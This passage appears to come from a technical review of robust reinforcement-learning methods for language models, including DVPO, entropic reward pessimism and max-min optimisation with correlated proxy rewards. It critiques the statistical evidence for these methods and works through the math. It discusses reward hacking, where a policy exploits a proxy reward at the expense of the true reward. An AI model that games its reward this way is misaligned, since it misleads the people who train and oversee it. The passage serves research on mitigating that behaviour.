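The minimum critic scored 1.3 points higher than PPO after training on mathematics but 1.1 points lower after training on science, so it shows no consistent benefit. DVPO scored highest in both cases, but its lead depends heavily on one small test. After training on mathematics, DVPO averaged 5.9 points more than the minimum critic on the four mathematics tests, and 5.0 of those points came from AIME24, a competition with 30 problems.

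DVPO scored 56.67% on AIME24, and the minimum critic scored 36.67%. All the AIME24 scores are multiples of 1/60, which suggests two attempts at each problem, so the gap is 12 correct attempts out of 60. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 9 points. This standard error excludes variation between training runs, which the paper does not measure, as it reports one score for each method and test, without repeated seeds or confidence intervals.

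The science tests add little evidence. After training on science, 97% of DVPO's lead over the minimum critic came from the mathematics tests. On GPQA, a set of science questions, every method scored between 2% and 6%, while guessing would score 25% on the standard version, which has four choices per question. Either the models answered in a different format or the scoring missed many of their answers.

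Zhu and colleagues also tested the components of DVPO after training on science. With only the basic quantile loss, DVPO averaged 36.63, below PPO's 37.34. Adding the other terms raised the average to 39.63. The last terms added, for tail shape and curvature, contributed 1.0 point of that gain, including 0.7 from AIME24.

The result is also sensitive to the settings. With 50, 100 or 500 quantiles instead of 200, the average fell to between 37.0 and 38.4. With a risk setting of 0, 0.05 or 0.2 instead of 0.1, it fell to between 36.4 and 37.4. Three of these six alternatives did worse than PPO. The comparisons use the same seven tests as the main results, so the score of the best setting chosen from them would overstate how well the method works on new questions.

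In the dialogue experiments, a reward model supplied the rewards and GPT-4o graded the conversations. The model scored 86.26 before training, 86.79 after training with DVPO, 85.20 with PPO, and 28.75 with GRPO. DVPO therefore avoided most of the damage that noisy rewards did to some other methods, but it improved the model very little. The model trained with the minimum critic has no dialogue score because its responses did not follow the required format.

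The ranking was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, after training on science, with DVPO scoring 34.47, PPO 32.45 and the minimum critic 31.72. The closest thing to a replication is the DFPO paper, which is from the same group and does not include DVPO in its comparisons. In that paper, two methods without critics averaged about 1.5 points more after training on mathematics than they did in the DVPO paper, which indicates how much the scores can vary. Against these newer scores, DVPO's lead over the best of them would be 1.5 points instead of 3.0. DFPO itself, which replaces the separate quantiles with a continuous model of the return distribution, scored 39.34 after training on mathematics, slightly less than DVPO.

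Independent work suggests that part of a distributional critic's benefit may be unrelated to risk or noise. *Start Classifying* replaced PPO's single value estimate with probabilities for 101 possible values and gave the policy only their mean. It trained this critic on smoothed targets, which spread some probability to neighbouring values. The average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 15.88 to 18.74, with 256 attempts at each problem. Without the smoothing, the average was 14.86 with the same 101 outputs, so the way the critic learns matters more than the number of outputs. The rewards came from a checker with known answers, so the experiment does not test corrupted labels.

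### A worst case with a cost

A learner can also be pessimistic about the reward itself, before the critic uses it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution p over possible rewards R. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) An imagined adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to lower the average reward, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p for doing so. The effective reward is

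r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + β KL(Q‖p) }.

To find the minimum, let C = E_p[e^(−R/β)] and define Q* as p multiplied by e^(−R/β)/C. This distribution shifts probability towards low rewards. Rearranging its definition gives R = −β log C − β log(Q*/p). Substituting this for R above yields

E_Q[R] + β KL(Q‖p) = −β log C + β KL(Q‖Q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*. The effective reward is therefore

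r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−R/β)],

which is known as the entropic risk measure. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ − σ²/(2β). The adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β and pays half of that reduction as its cost.

| Response | μ | σ | Effective reward, β = 1 | Effective reward, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Unusual | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

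The familiar response is better at β = 1, where the adversary can change the distribution with little penalty, but the unusual one is better at β = 4. The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches 0, so averaging several reward models and taking their minimum are the two extremes of the same rule.

Subtracting a multiple of the variance is exact for normal distributions but can be too pessimistic for others. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a reward of 1 and the other two give 0. At β = 1, the exact rule gives 0.70 and the normal formula gives 0.71. At β = 0.1, the exact rule gives 0.16 but the normal formula gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten estimates. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few estimates give little information about the distribution's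 shape beyond its mean and variance.

RLHF uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for this penalty and the one that controls pessimism, which leaves no extra setting to tune, though they note that the two penalties serve different purposes and need not match. They also derive an optimistic version from a Bayesian argument, where uncertainty raises the effective reward to μ + σ²/(2β) for normally distributed rewards. Pessimism therefore comes from the decision to guard against an adversary, not from uncertainty alone.

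The analysis is theoretical, and its practical value depends on how well calibrated p is. An ordinary reward model gives one number without a measure of uncertainty, and if the models in an ensemble make the same mistake, they give a narrow distribution around the wrong reward. The rule is also vulnerable to false low rewards. If nine models give a response 1 and a faulty one gives it −20, the effective reward at β = 1 is about −17.7.

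### A worst case over correlated rewards

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider errors that a reward model may make with complete confidence. They call the available reward a proxy for the unknown true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as the model before training.

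Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that has a given correlation k with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. Scale the proxy and the possible true rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Its lowest possible true reward is then

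kP − √(1 − k²) √(χ² − P²).

To see why, write any reward in the set as k times the proxy plus √(1 − k²) times an unknown component that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy gains kP from the proxy component. Its loss on the unknown component depends on how far it departs from the reference policy in ways that the proxy does not explain. The squared size of the departure is χ², and the proxy explains P² of it, so the unexplained part has size √(χ² − P²). In the worst case, the unknown component points in the opposite direction to this unexplained part.

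Suppose a reference policy gives four responses equally often, and their scaled proxy rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. One new policy always gives the top response. Another gives the top response half the time and each middle response a quarter of the time, and never gives the worst.

| Policy | P | χ² | Worst case, k = 0.5 | Worst case, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top response | 1.41 | 3 | −0.16 | 0.84 |
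| Moderate shift | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

At k = 0.5, always choosing the top response could be worse than the reference policy, which scores 0. The moderate policy changes each probability in proportion to the proxy reward, so its departure from the reference policy has no unexplained part, and it improves on that policy under every reward in the set. The earlier method ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation) penalises the whole of √χ², so it would penalise this safe change too.

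Liu and colleagues prove that the formula is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement if the true reward is in the set and the policy only does things that the reference policy sometimes does. The set does not limit the rewards for any other behaviour, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low.

The experiments tested the max-min method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering, and in an RLHF task, with five training runs each. In the RLHF task, the proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters and the "true" reward from one with 8 billion, so the "true" reward was also a learned approximation. The max-min method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and stayed competitive on true reward. In the RLHF task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case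 return than the max-min method.

The max-min method maximises worst-case return, so its advantage on that measure is unsurprising. A more independent test used 1,000 reward functions sampled at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The max-min policies had higher average rewards and less variation than ORPO's over a wide range of levels.

Two other choices limit the evidence. Liu and colleagues excluded runs from the worst-case score if the policy did something the reference policy never did, and reported how often this happened, although possible losses are unlimited in these cases. They also had no principled way to choose k, so they used a search and settled on values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. Some of the improvement comes from estimating the departure from the reference policy more accurately, since training that estimator longer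 also improved ORPO.

### Which reward errors each method can correct

The minimum critic and DVPO can reduce errors that arise during critic training, but both still learn from the rewards they are given. Entropic pessimism can detect a bad response with a high average score if the reward models score it differently. The max-min method can limit the damage even when the scores agree, because its penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

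None of these methods reliably corrects a wrong majority label. In the example where the wrong answer has a 60% majority, every critic head learns to predict a reward of 1 for it. The entropic rule changes nothing if it treats the label as certain. If it instead treats the model's answer frequencies as probabilities of being correct, the effective rewards at β = 1 are 0.48 for the wrong answer and 0.29 for the right one, so the wrong answer still ranks higher.

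For the max-min method, the label's correlation with the truth on this question is −1, so no positive k describes it. The correlation over the whole dataset can still be positive if most labels are right. The guarantee then covers the policy's average improvement, but the policy may learn the wrong answer to this question.
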